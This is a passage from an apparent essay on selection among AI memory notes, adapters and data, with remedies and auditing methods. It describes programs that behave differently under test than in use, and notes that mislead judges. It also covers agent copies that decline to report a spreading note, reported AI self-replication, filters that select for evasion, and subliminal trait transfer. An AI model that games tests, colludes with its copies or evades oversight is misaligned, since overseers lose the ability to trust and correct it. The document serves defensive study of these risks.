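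Several rules can be active at once, and all of them share the reward whether or not they helped, so a rule can gain points without contributing. Suppose three rules together solve a problem worth 120 points and share the reward equally, so each gets 40. If a fourth rule posts an irrelevant message at the same moment, each gets 30, and nothing in this reward makes the genetic algorithm less likely to copy the fourth rule than the others. With nine such irrelevant rules, each share falls to 10, and a useful rule that bid more than 10 for its turn loses points every time the system succeeds.

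Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, proposed a market, the Hayek Machine, in which an agent gains by improving the performance of the whole. Only one agent at a time owns the situation. The highest bidder buys it from the current owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives, and sells to the next bidder. If agent i pays bᵢ, earns a reward of rᵢ and sells for bᵢ₊₁, its profit is

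rᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ.

When you add up the profits of a chain of agents, the payments between them cancel, leaving the sum of the rewards minus the first agent's bid. The agents as a group can therefore become richer only through rewards from outside. An agent that buys a situation worth 50 points and does nothing can expect to sell it for about 50, and it has to outbid agents that would have improved the situation to get a turn.

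In Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, new agents can enter the market only if they have greater expected utility than their direct competitors. The Hayek Machine learned to solve harder block-stacking problems than any earlier learning program. The details of ownership matter, and Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, treats later work by Baum and Igor Durdanovic as an inquiry into which property and payment rules keep such an economy stable.

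*Economy of Minds* (2026) applies the idea to agents that share one frozen language model and differ in their prompts. Each agent has a bid, a store of wealth and two prompts, one that determines when it may act and one that guides its actions. The population changes between rounds of tasks. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the tasks have included mathematics, finance and hardware design.

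Many memory banks assign credit more as Holland's systems did. If a job goes well and the bank raises the rating of all four notes the agent retrieved, a useless note among them gains as much as the other three. Charging notes for the attention they take up would discourage this free-riding. But conserved payments tie a fragment's wealth only to the reward, so if the reward comes from a judge that overrates long answers, the market will favour notes that make answers longer.

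### Copying and problem-solving in a digital soup

In Holland's and Baum's systems, the program did the copying. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, let copying evolve too. They filled a grid with 524,288 random 32-byte programs and divided it into 32 areas, each with its own polynomial to calculate.

When two programs interacted, the computer joined their code together, ran it, and split the result into two programs again. A program reproduced if running the code happened to copy it over its partner. If a program had just passed a test on its area's polynomial, its chance of interacting rose from 0.3 to as much as 1, less a penalty for slow calculations.

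Self-copying and problem-solving both appeared, but the first successful copiers made the system worse at its tasks. Each was a long chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time, which filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation. The number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread, then recovered when a more compact type took over. The compact type copied a whole block with a single instruction, so most of its bytes were free.

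The useless copiers could spread despite the test because a program's number of descendants is roughly its chance of interacting multiplied by its chance of making a working copy in an interaction. A program that solved its task but couldn't copy itself had a high chance of interacting but almost no chance of making a working copy, while one that copied itself perfectly and solved nothing still had a 0.3 chance of interacting. The early decline therefore happened because the design let programs that failed the test keep reproducing and made the code for copying compete for space with the code for the task.

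Later, those same features brought the two abilities together. The compact copiers survived mutations better, so they would have taken over anyway, but they did so much faster when there were tasks to solve. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction, another compact type evolved. It took over reliably when there were tasks, but without them the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

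In a minority of runs, the penalty for slow calculations led to programs that ran differently under test than when they reproduced. During a test, one of the processor's registers held the input, which was non-zero 15 times out of 16, while during an interaction that register always held zero. The programs checked the register and stopped early if it wasn't zero. This only saved steps, and the programs still had to give correct answers. But it means that selection can favor programs that use a difference between test and normal operation, even when the programs are only 32 bytes long.

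A control version copied programs automatically and exactly and solved more of the hard tasks than the version in which copying had to evolve. AI pipelines also copy their fragments, so a note doesn't need text that promotes its own copying. Words such as "carry this lesson forward" may still give a note more descendants, and they take up space that could hold something useful.

### Breeders, farm animals and feral AI

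A designer could repair each of these programs by changing a rule. The larger dispute about evolving AI is over what happens when many companies and users do the copying and no one controls the rules. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish systems. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his case in *The Selfish Machine?*, AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some of their features, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, with altruism only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or where favours are returned, and Hendrycks doubts that these will apply to advanced AI systems.

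Boudry and Friederich agree that the minimum conditions hold, but they deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's graded features to argue that AI evolution is far from the paradigm cases. Engineers redesign systems in large steps, with some understanding of what a change will do, and borrow ideas across lineages. Above all, people choose which systems to keep. This makes AI development more like animal domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. They accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

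Müller and colleagues draw a similar distinction, between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. They count older genetic algorithms as breeder scenarios and Tierra as an ecosystem. They think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem end, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people wrote the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. By the definitions both sides use, he is right to call this breeding. The risk in such a system is that the test measures the wrong thing, as Eurisko's Worth score did.

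Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Müller and colleagues think that domestication is a poor reason to expect AI to stay under human control. According to a caption on the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's web page *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control over their reproduction. Developers will probably breed AI for greater cognitive ability, which may erode that control. Boudry answers that decades of selecting stronger chess programs haven't made them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so playing better gives it no influence over its own copying. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about agents that can write and run code.

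They also disagree about decentralised copying. Müller and colleagues say that when anyone can modify and share a model, the result resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares decentralised copying to the medieval breeding of crops and dogs, which thousands of people did without a common plan. He adds that because people have so many different preferences, all AI is less likely to evolve in one direction. However, people on Hugging Face made similar changes to the same models, which counts somewhat against this because it shows that many independent choices can still push in one direction.

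### The exchange of July 2026

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) presented Boudry's argument to general readers in May, and a shorter version then appeared as a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller and colleagues replied there on 2 July. They appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that if society could collapse, governments should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. They also cited reports that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and had exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves without authorisation.

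In his online response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution also does harm, and blames it for avoidable deaths where it held back nuclear power and vaccines. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as Müller and colleagues do, so in practice they disagree mostly about how urgent the danger is and how much else to regulate.

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that breeders of complex AI will probably be able to judge only its outward behaviour, or phenotype, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This shows that breeding by outward traits can work. It is a weaker answer to the worry that tests of behaviour will miss rare catastrophic failures, because a dog breeder can tolerate an occasional bad dog.

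Tests can easily miss such failures. If a system fails disastrously in one job out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If the flaw also slightly improves the test score, the breeder will favour systems that have it. Each of those systems would then fail about five times over 50,000 jobs in normal use.

The two sides also differ over deception. Müller and colleagues say it can give AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolves or emerges from training. Boudry replies that deception in biology serves an interest, and that genes have interests only because their future numbers depend on what they do. He argues that a deployed language model's misleading someone has no effect on how many copies of it there will be, so what looks like deception is imitation of human text. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning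 acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

### Ecosystems inside bred systems

Drexler's remark may be reassuring about whole systems, but it is a reason to look at their parts. By Boudry's standard, a memory entry can have more of an interest than the chatbot that reads it, because the entry's number of descendants depends on its effects. If the chatbot stores only the answers that a judge approves, notes that mislead the judge can leave more descendants than accurate ones. Boudry doesn't require the notes to intend this. His example is a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators.

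His argument about domestication depends on whether people's preferences explain what spreads. He says that calling a poodle's genes selfish adds nothing, since people wanted fluffy dogs. The same applies when a developer picks an adapter for its test results. But nobody wanted the customer-service agents to restate every request. That note spread because of how the search ranked entries and how the agent wrote new ones. A company can therefore breed its agents carefully and still have an ecosystem in their memory banks. In the two-level equation, breeding agents controls the term for selection between agents but not the term for selection within them.

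Boudry and Friederich's point about borrowing applies differently to fragments. When developers move adapters and notes from one agent to another, they tangle the agents' family trees, which weakens selection among whole agents. But each adapter or note can still have a clear line of descent. Transfer even frees it from dependence on a single agent, as mating does for the short genomes in yeast.

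Several of Müller and colleagues' warnings matter less here. Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves matters for whole systems, but fragments don't need that ability because pipelines already copy them. Testing is also less limited to outward behaviour. An auditor can read a note, remove it and run the job again, while a dog breeder couldn't do any of this with a gene. But reading doesn't help much with an adapter's weights, or with lists of numbers that pass on a preference for owls to models trained on them.

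Boudry says that a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Few memory banks will run that long undisturbed, which supports him on this question. His critics have a stronger case on simpler traits, because a simple phrase with a large enough advantage can take over most of a bank in a few rounds. Fragments are therefore more likely to cause harm through a build-up of useless or mistaken habits than by producing an agent with ambitions.

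Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but that is a poor guide to a small, closed pipeline. A fast-copying mutant wiped out one of Hintze's populations. In nature, too, biologists can mostly study only the parasites and hosts that have survived.

Finally, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control selects for ways around it, as antibiotics do for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". The warning applies to fragments, but the conclusion is too strict for them. Return to the carriers that leave 1.5 descendants each, 90% of which keep the words, while other notes leave 0.9. If a filter catches 90% of the new carriers that use the original wording but only half of those with a paraphrase, the paraphrase leaves five times as many surviving copies. The filter has selected for evasion.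 But each paraphrased carrier still leaves only

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675

carriers, fewer than the 0.9 descendants of an ordinary note, so its share of the bank shrinks. With these numbers, a filter is strict enough if it catches more than a third of every version that arises, and it fails once a version appears that it catches less often than that.

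## Breaking the conditions

While a type of note is rare, it spreads only if it leaves more intact copies than an ordinary note leaves descendants (fW_A > W_B). An operator can prevent this by ending the copying, making it less faithful, keeping new variants out, or evening out the number of descendants each note leaves, but these measures affect useful notes as well as harmful ones.

The memory bank from the worked example shows how strong a remedy has to be. At the start, 20% of its notes contain the words "carry this lesson forward". These carriers leave 1.5 descendants each on average, and 90% of those descendants keep the words. The other notes leave 0.9 descendants each.

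| Remedy | Carriers in the next generation | Carriers after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 55% |
| At most one descendant per note | 22% | 32% |
| No new notes | 20% | 20% |
| Equal copying | 18% | 12% |
| Fidelity of 0.5 | 15% | 5% |
| Equal copying and fidelity of 0.5 | 10% | Under 1% |

If all notes are copied equally, the share of new notes containing the words is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because paraphrasing still removes the words from a tenth of the carriers' descendants. With a fidelity of 0.5, carriers still leave more descendants than other notes, but only 150 of the 1,020 new notes contain the words.

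### Ending the copying

An operator can bar the agent's own text from the store and fill it only with outside material, such as manuals, customer records and tool results. Notes then have no offspring, though existing carriers keep lengthening replies until somebody removes them. The agent also stops learning from its jobs. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, EHRAgent did less than half as well with a frozen memory bank as when it could add answers that passed a strict check.

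Closing one store also leaves others open. Redwood Research points out that a shared codebase, a company's Slack workspace, or training that updates a model every few days can act as long-term memory. For example, an agent that can't save notes can still leave comments in the code for other agents to read.

Rebuilding from original sources is less drastic. The operator keeps raw records of every job, deletes the agent's notes at intervals and has it write new ones without seeing the old. This takes storage and computing time, and it fails if the old notes have already shaped the records. For example, if the agent restated a request in full because it was following an old note, reading that transcript may lead it to write the same note again. Records of what customers and tools did are safer sources than records of what the agent wrote.

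A reset returns the bank to a checked snapshot. If the check missed carriers that make up 1% of the snapshot, the operator has to reset about every five generations to keep them below 10%. Each reset also deletes anything useful the agent has learned since the snapshot.

Redwood Research also suggests using several independent memory banks, or giving some instances no memory. If a phrase arises in one of ten equal banks and can't leave it, it can never appear in more than a tenth of all notes. But the same model can still invent the same phrase in each bank, and a good lesson can't leave its bank either. Redwood Research favours regular audits, help from the AI itself, and a monitor that doesn't share the agent's memory. It doesn't include resets or separate banks among the measures it expects to remove much of the risk at little cost.

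### Making copies less faithful

Carriers in the example die out if fidelity falls below 0.6. An operator could lower fidelity by having a model rewrite each note before storing it, but a careless rewrite damages useful details just as much. A fixed form with fields for the situation, the action and the result works better, because it keeps the 200-euro limit in the refund rule but has no field for "carry this lesson forward".

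Rewriting fails when a trait is part of the meaning, since a good paraphrase of "carry this lesson forward" keeps the instruction. It can also fail when the meaning is harmless, because of subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these. When the animal was the dolphin, the trained copy named it as its favourite 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been chance.

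The result was nearly the same when the sentences were negative about the animal. Paraphrases of statements such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing" raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points when the model that wrote them had been instructed to love dolphins. Without that instruction, its paraphrases of the same statements had no clear effect. The preference therefore came from the paraphrasing model, so an operator who uses a model to clean notes or data by rewriting them may add that model's traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each text and testing that model directly. They studied only one model, as both teacher and student, and only animal preferences.

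Detection may improve. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found hidden transfer of animal preferences in all eight new training tasks it tried. It also presents STIFLE, a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

For adapters and whole models, the counterpart of rewriting is retraining from fresh weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to suppress its Korean. A little more training on Korean text quickly restored the ability. When they instead trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, the new model kept the English and was much slower to relearn Korean.

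A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN.

Here θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). The damaged copy then learns to imitate the undamaged model. At the method's strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing.

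These results seem to conflict with those of Gisler and colleagues, since in one case a hidden ability did not pass to the new model and in the other a hidden preference did. Two differences probably explain this. The suppressed model no longer showed its Korean, whereas the preference for dolphins was active while the other model wrote. The new model in the Korean experiment also had different starting weights from its teacher, and hidden preferences pass much more weakly between unrelated models. Replacement adapters normally use the same base model as the old ones, so an operator who wants to cut the inheritance should train the new adapter on the original data and not on the old adapter's outputs.

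### Freezing, signing and reviewing

Selection cannot occur among identical copies of a fragment, and an operator can use digital signatures to keep the copies identical. A program computes a signature from a file's contents and a secret key. The pipeline loads only files whose signatures match their contents, so it rejects any copy that has changed by even one bit.

A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The review before approval has to establish whether the file is harmless. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful variants but sees each one only once, when it first enters the bank. If 20 harmful variants arrive, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and from then on nothing hinders its copies. Reviewing every new note works better even with a much weaker reviewer, though it requires far more reading. The number of carriers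 in the example falls if the reviewer catches more than a third of them in each generation.

Redwood Research warns that if operators give this work to another copy of the agent, a copy that has read the spreading note may agree with it and choose not to report it. A copy without access to the bank avoids this problem, but may lack the context to recognise a bad note.

Freezing also makes a bank go out of date, because it can't adjust when the tasks change. Xiong's team sorted the tasks of EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups and ran the groups one after another, so the work changed abruptly twice. Banks that kept adding and deleting entries under a strict check generally lost little accuracy.

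### Evening out the copying

The table shows that carriers still spread when each note is limited to one descendant. If copying is otherwise independent, 78% of carriers and 59% of other notes have at least one descendant, so carriers keep an advantage of about 1.3 to 1. With a fidelity of 0.9, they spread whenever this ratio is above 1/0.9, or 1.11. The limit only lowers the share at which they settle, from 75% to 58%, because it holds back single notes with many descendants, and the carriers' success comes from many notes that each do slightly better than average.

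A quota for each group of similar notes would work if it kept the group's share of parents no higher than its share of the bank. But the software would have to identify the notes in each group, and it could miss a reworded carrier.

The operator can make retention random without recognizing carriers, either by deleting notes by lottery or by giving them all the same lifespan. Choosing parents by lottery is a stronger measure, but the lottery has to cover most of the copying. In the example, rare carriers die out only if the lottery picks more than five in six parents.

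Usage counts are a common cause of unequal copying, and operators can remove them from the rules for deletion and promotion. Popular notes then last no longer than the rest. The search still picks some notes as parents more often than others. Choosing four at random from the twenty best matches would reduce this, but some examples would be less relevant. Operators can still log the counts for auditors.

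If usage counts reflect how useful notes are, giving them up means losing more of the useful notes. Suppose a fifth of the notes provide nearly all the benefit. A clean-up by usage could halve the bank and keep almost all of those notes, while a lottery would delete half of them on average. A compromise, modelled on Baum's market, is to deduct credit from notes for the attention they take up, so that frequent retrieval helps only notes that improve results.

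### When selection is worth keeping

The same arithmetic applies to a useful note. If the refund rule makes up 20% of a bank and leaves 1.5 descendants because it helps jobs succeed, its share falls to 18% in the next generation under equal copying and to 15% under a fidelity of 0.5. In the Price equation with usefulness as the trait, equal copying sets Cov(w, u) to zero, which is an improvement if the covariance was negative and a loss if it was positive.

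An operator can find out which case applies by comparing the pipeline with a frozen one. The three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* allow this comparison. In two of the set-ups below, a judge decided which entries to add and which to delete for poor results. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly:

| Agent | Frozen bank | Language model as judge | Check against known answers |
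|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 16.9 | 32.0 | 42.7 |
| AgentDriver | 40.5 | 34.0 | 51.8 |
| Intrusion detector | 60.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |

All three agents did better with selected entries than with a frozen bank when the check was reliable, but two of them did better with a frozen bank when the language model was the judge. The gain from selection didn't come entirely from having a larger bank. When Xiong's team capped EHRAgent's bank at its original size of 100 entries and deleted the least useful whenever it overflowed, the agent still did much better than with a frozen bank of the same size.

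Deliberate selection is therefore the better choice when the operator has a good held-out measure, meaning a test on tasks that played no part in producing the fragments. The fragments must also be unable to change the scores, which Eurisko's heuristics were able to do.

Even a fair test tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose 50 adapters all have a true success rate of 70%. If each takes its own random test of 200 tasks, its score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and the best of the 50 will score about 77% on average. An operator who promotes that adapter gains nothing. A second test on new tasks would show this, because the adapter would probably score about 70%.

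A good score on one quality also does not measure the others, so the held-out measure should include the behaviour that human control depends on, such as whether an agent accepts the deletion of its notes.

### Making the whole the unit of selection

Animals face the same problem with their cells. Their bodies leave some of the conditions for selection among cells in place, but make a cell's long-term success depend on the success of the whole body. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinization. He places living things on three scales, which Burian describes: how narrow a bottleneck they pass through, how far reproduction is left to specialised parts, and how much the parts depend on each other. Dennett notes in his review (in Dennett and colleagues) that people and oaks rank high on these scales, while aspen groves and buffalo herds do not.

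An animal's bottleneck is the fertilised egg. All its cells descend from that one cell and start out nearly identical, so selection among them has little to work with. Most of the variation lies between animals. The same shift occurs if an operator starts each new memory bank from n notes, picked at random from an old bank in which carriers have a share p. The average variation inside the new banks is then

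p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n),

and the variation between them is p(1 − p)/n. With 100 founding notes, 99% of the variation stays inside the banks. With five, 80% does, and with one, none.

A pipeline can start every agent from the same small, audited set of notes, with one version of each lesson the agent needs. The set is comparable to the complete genome in an egg, since no agent could work from a single note. A reviewer can read 50 notes much more carefully than 5,000. Using the same set also removes the differences between agents, so selection has nothing to act on at either level until the agents write new notes. However, each restart erases any lesson outside the set.

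Many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, early in life. O'Connor explains that this lowers the feature S for the body's other cells, because a liver cell adds nothing to the next generation however fast it divides. In the same symposium, the philosopher Kim Sterelny points out that plants don't set aside a germ line early, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in its seeds.

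A pipeline's operator can keep working copies separate from the copies passed on to new agents. Agents read a master set but can't write to it. Each agent keeps its own notes in a working bank, which the operator deletes when the agent's term ends. Copies of a note can fill half of that bank and still leave no descendants in the next generation. The separation breaks down as soon as someone fills the master set from the best-performing agent's bank, which is an obvious shortcut.

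If applied strictly, this arrangement also prevents lessons from being passed on. An operator can let some through by having a separate model write them from scratch using the raw records, then testing them. A lesson then enters the master set because of the evidence for it, regardless of how many copies are in the working banks.

Mutual dependence works by making the parts succeed or fail together. In Sterelny's summary of Godfrey-Smith's argument, this is true of a bacterium's genes, which mostly sit on one chromosome. An operator can imitate this by releasing the base model, adapters, prompts and master notes as one signed bundle that others can copy only as a whole. Bundling slows improvement, because nobody can replace a part without retesting the whole bundle, and useless parts get copied along with good ones. It fails whenever users can take the bundle apart.

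A new agent should take its notes from only one parent, because merging two parents' notes can let a harmful note into a healthy line. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, observes that harmful mitochondrial mutations could spread unchecked if offspring got mitochondria from both parents. The short genomes in yeast spread through mating in this way.

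### How parts escape

A cancer is a cell line that has escaped the body's controls on division. It usually dies with its host because it has no route into the germ line. Similarly, a note in a pipeline can take over one agent's working bank and may do a lot of damage there, but the next restart removes it.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours whose cells pass from one animal to another in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several shellfish. These tumours have outlived their original hosts by many generations, gathering mutations under natural selection, and Rainey counts them as Darwinian populations in their own right. A note in an agent's memory bank can spread in the same way if agents exchange messages, read each other's files or share a tool that stores text. Resetting one bank at a time then fails, because the other agents soon copy the note back into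 it. The operator has to close the shared route or reset all the banks together.

Transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, escape in a different way. An egg contains the whole genome, including every copy a transposon has made, so a one-cell bottleneck doesn't remove them. The biologist David Queller, also writing in the symposium, notes that Godfrey-Smith accepts such selfish elements as cases of selection on genes but is doubtful about most other cases.

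A sentence could spread through an audited set of notes in the same way. If "restate the request in full" appears in one note and the agent adds it to nine more while tidying the set, the number of notes stays the same but there are now ten copies of the sentence. An auditor who checks only whether each note is accurate may pass all ten. The auditor should also count repeated sentences across the set, as deduplication does for training data. Escape isn't always permanent, though. According to Rainey's 2023 paper, some transposons became trapped in bacterial genomes, and now they and the bacteria reproduce as one.

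### Selection imposed from outside

Bodies took a very long time to evolve controls over their cells, but a whole can become a unit of selection without such controls. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond in which bacteria can get enough oxygen only at the surface, where they form mats around reed stems. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge. When one mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another colonise the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one they came from. The mats vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, though the bacteria only grow and drift. Cells that multiply fast but make a short-lived mat lose out in the long run.

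Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea with two strains of bacteria that differed only in fluorescent colour, red or green. They put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. Green cells grew slightly faster, and when the experimenters chose wells at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. Mixed communities survived when they chose the yellowest wells instead.

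The green cells kept their advantage throughout, but selection on whole wells outweighed it, partly because the samples were small. Drawing 100 cells from an even mixture gives a standard deviation of five percentage points in the share of green cells, so each round produced some wells with less green than their parent wells.

Stronger selection on whole agents would also have helped the operator of the ten customer-service agents. Carriers rose from 40% to 50% of all notes in a month, even though the better agents got more clones. If the operator had kept only the better five and cloned each twice, carriers would have fallen to 33%. But the ten new agents would all have been alike, so selection between them would have had no effect, and carriers would have reached 50% a month later.

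Small founding samples restore the differences. Suppose the operator runs many such agents, starts each bank from a random sample of its parent's notes, and again keeps the better half at the end of the month. From a starting share of 33%, carriers rise to about 46% with samples of 100 notes and 35% with samples of ten, but fall to 26% with samples of five. Samples that small would also lose most of the agent's useful lessons, so an audited set is usually more practical than a random one.

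The outside structure has to stay in place until the parts evolve interactions that keep their mixture stable without it. Rainey expects that the two strains would eventually do this under continued selection, and models support that expectation. If an operator stops choosing among the wholes before then, the parts compete as before. Whoever runs the structure also decides what it favours. Rainey raises this concern about societies that might one day link people's reproduction to AI devices, and it applies equally to a company that scores its agents on the wrong measure.

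### A design for each kind of fragment

**Adapters.** The operator should release adapters frozen and signed, bundled with the base model and router they were tested with. Traffic figures shouldn't influence which adapter the next one is built from. If an adapter needs replacing, the operator should train the replacement from the base model on documented data. Evolutionary search is worth using where a good held-out measure exists, but the operator should run it on a separate system, give new adapters time to train before they compete, and confirm the winner on a fresh set of tasks. People who take adapters from a public hub can't control what happens there, but they can keep a signed copy of the version they tested and test later versions before using them.

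**Memory entries.** An agent's memory should have three parts: a log of what customers and tools did, a working bank that belongs to one agent and expires on a fixed date, and a small master set that agents can only read. A model that hasn't seen the working banks drafts new lessons from the log, using a form with fixed fields. A draft enters the master set if it passes review and improves results on held-out jobs. Where no reliable test exists, people should update the master set by hand, because updating memory with an unreliable judge can give worse results than not updating it at all. Agents learn more slowly under this design than when they share notes freely. For an agent that does low-risk work and gets clear feedback, such as whether its code runs, a single bank with a strict storage rule may be enough.

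**Data fragments.** Developers should keep their original data unmixed and label all generated text with the model that wrote it. They can then use generated text to train one model and leave it out of the next model's data. Each new model should start from the same base, so that traits can't build up in the weights. Generated text is safer if it comes from a tested model with a different base from the model being trained. Filters should remove reworded duplicates as well as exact ones. None of these measures works fully for text from the web, where labels are missing and other companies' models have written an unknown share. Developers can give more weight to web pages saved before language models were common, but those pages contain nothing about recent events.

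## Checking that the conditions stay broken

A remedy that works when an operator installs it can fail later. An engineer may add a clean-up rule that favours frequently used adapters, or the agent may produce a paraphrase that the filter seldom catches. To notice such changes, the operator needs a record of what the pipeline copies and a way to tell whether a trait spread because it had an advantage or by chance.

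### A lineage log

The log should have a row for every fragment, including deleted ones. If a note's row disappears with the note, the auditor sees only the survivors and overestimates how many descendants a typical note leaves.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Identifier and creation time | Counting individuals and placing them in generations |
| Parents, with an estimate of each one's influence | Counting descendants |
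| Process that made it, including the model version | Telling inheritance from a change in the writer |
| Times used | Finding out whether popular fragments become parents more often |
| Reason kept or deleted | Finding the rule behind unequal survival |

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a record for memory entries that covers much of this. It includes each entry's identifier, writer, time and parents, with a weight for each parent's influence. A digital signature exposes later tampering, and the log records deletions as events. The record has no field for how often agents used an entry or why it was deleted, so an auditor would have to add both.

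A log of only the sources an agent cites would miss some parents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

Suppose a bank replaces all its notes every month, and in May 50 of its 1,000 notes contain a suspect phrase. The log shows that these 50 are the parents of 70 of June's 1,000 notes, and that 63 of the 70 keep the phrase. The other 950 notes are the parents of 930, four of which contain the phrase anyway. In the earlier notation,

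W_A = 70/50 = 1.4, W_B = 930/950 = 0.98 and f = 63/70 = 0.9.

The phrase's share has risen from 5% to 6.7%. Most of the rise comes from inheritance, because only four of the 67 new carriers lack a parent with the phrase. If that four jumped to 40 after the operator installed a new model, the likely cause would be the model's own tendency to produce the phrase.

Few systems keep records this complete. *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Of these, 153 deal with provenance, but most of those use static logs that don't trace which entries came from which. Developers can't log every phrase in training data in advance, but they can record which model wrote each generated text and which datasets that model was trained on, then count suspect phrases later.

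### Tagged controls

Biologists often follow neutral markers, stretches of DNA that have no effect on reproduction, to learn how much a population changes by chance. An operator can do the same with tags, which are harmless and so can stay in a working pipeline.

One kind of tag is invisible to the agent. The pipeline gives each note one of twenty random labels and passes a parent's label on to its offspring, but neither the search nor the model ever sees it. The labels can't affect copying, so their movements measure drift. Suppose each label starts at 5% of a bank of 1,000 notes, and one generation later the shares typically differ from 5% by 1 percentage point. The sampling formula for drift predicts only 0.7 points. Solving it for N gives

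0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475,

so the bank drifts like one with 475 notes. Biologists call this the effective population size. *Detecting and Quantifying Changing Selection Intensities from Time-Sampled Polymorphism Data* estimates it in a similar way, from the average fluctuation of neutral markers.

The other kind of tag is visible text with no useful meaning, such as "reference blue seven". The operator adds it to notes that lack the suspect phrase but resemble its carriers in length, age and topic. If the tag spreads as fast as the phrase, the phrase isn't the cause. The search may instead favour long notes, or the agent may copy any closing line it finds. If the tag stays rare while the phrase spreads, the phrase is much more likely to be the cause, though something else its carriers share could still be responsible. Adding the phrase itself to random notes, as described earlier, would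 show whether it is.

Dabas and colleagues used neutral memories as a comparable control. They also ran each scenario with no memory, which separated the effect of having any memory from the effect of its contents.

Tags can also hitchhike, becoming more common because the notes that carry them are popular. Lynch and Ho (2020) raise the same problem for genetic surveys in *The Limits to Estimating Population-Genetic Parameters with Temporal Data*. The operator should therefore use several tags and spread each one over many notes.

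### Estimating an advantage from a series of shares

If copying is exact, the ratio of carriers to other notes, p/(1 − p), is multiplied by W_A/W_B in every generation. Its logarithm therefore rises by a constant amount,

s = ln(W_A/W_B),

which is one form of what biologists call the selection coefficient. An s of 0.05 means that carriers leave about 5% more descendants. Lynch and Ho estimate s by fitting a straight line to the logarithm over time and taking its slope.

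When copying is inexact and carriers are rare, the slope is close to ln(fW_A/W_B). The slope falls to zero as loss comes to balance selection, so an auditor who sees a flat series needs to check the log to tell whether selection has stopped.

Two counts are enough for an estimate but not for a test. Here are the shares of a phrase in two banks:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
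| First bank | 10% | 12% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| Second bank | 10% | 16% | 12% | 19% | 15% | 20% |

From the first and last counts alone, both banks give

s = (1/5) × ln[(0.20/0.80)/(0.10/0.90)] = 0.16.

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, explain that a large change between two counts could come from selection or from strong drift in a small population. Their "frequency increment test" needs at least three counts. It divides each change in the share v by a measure of how large drift would make it,

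Y = (v_new − v_old) / √(2v_old(1 − v_old)t),

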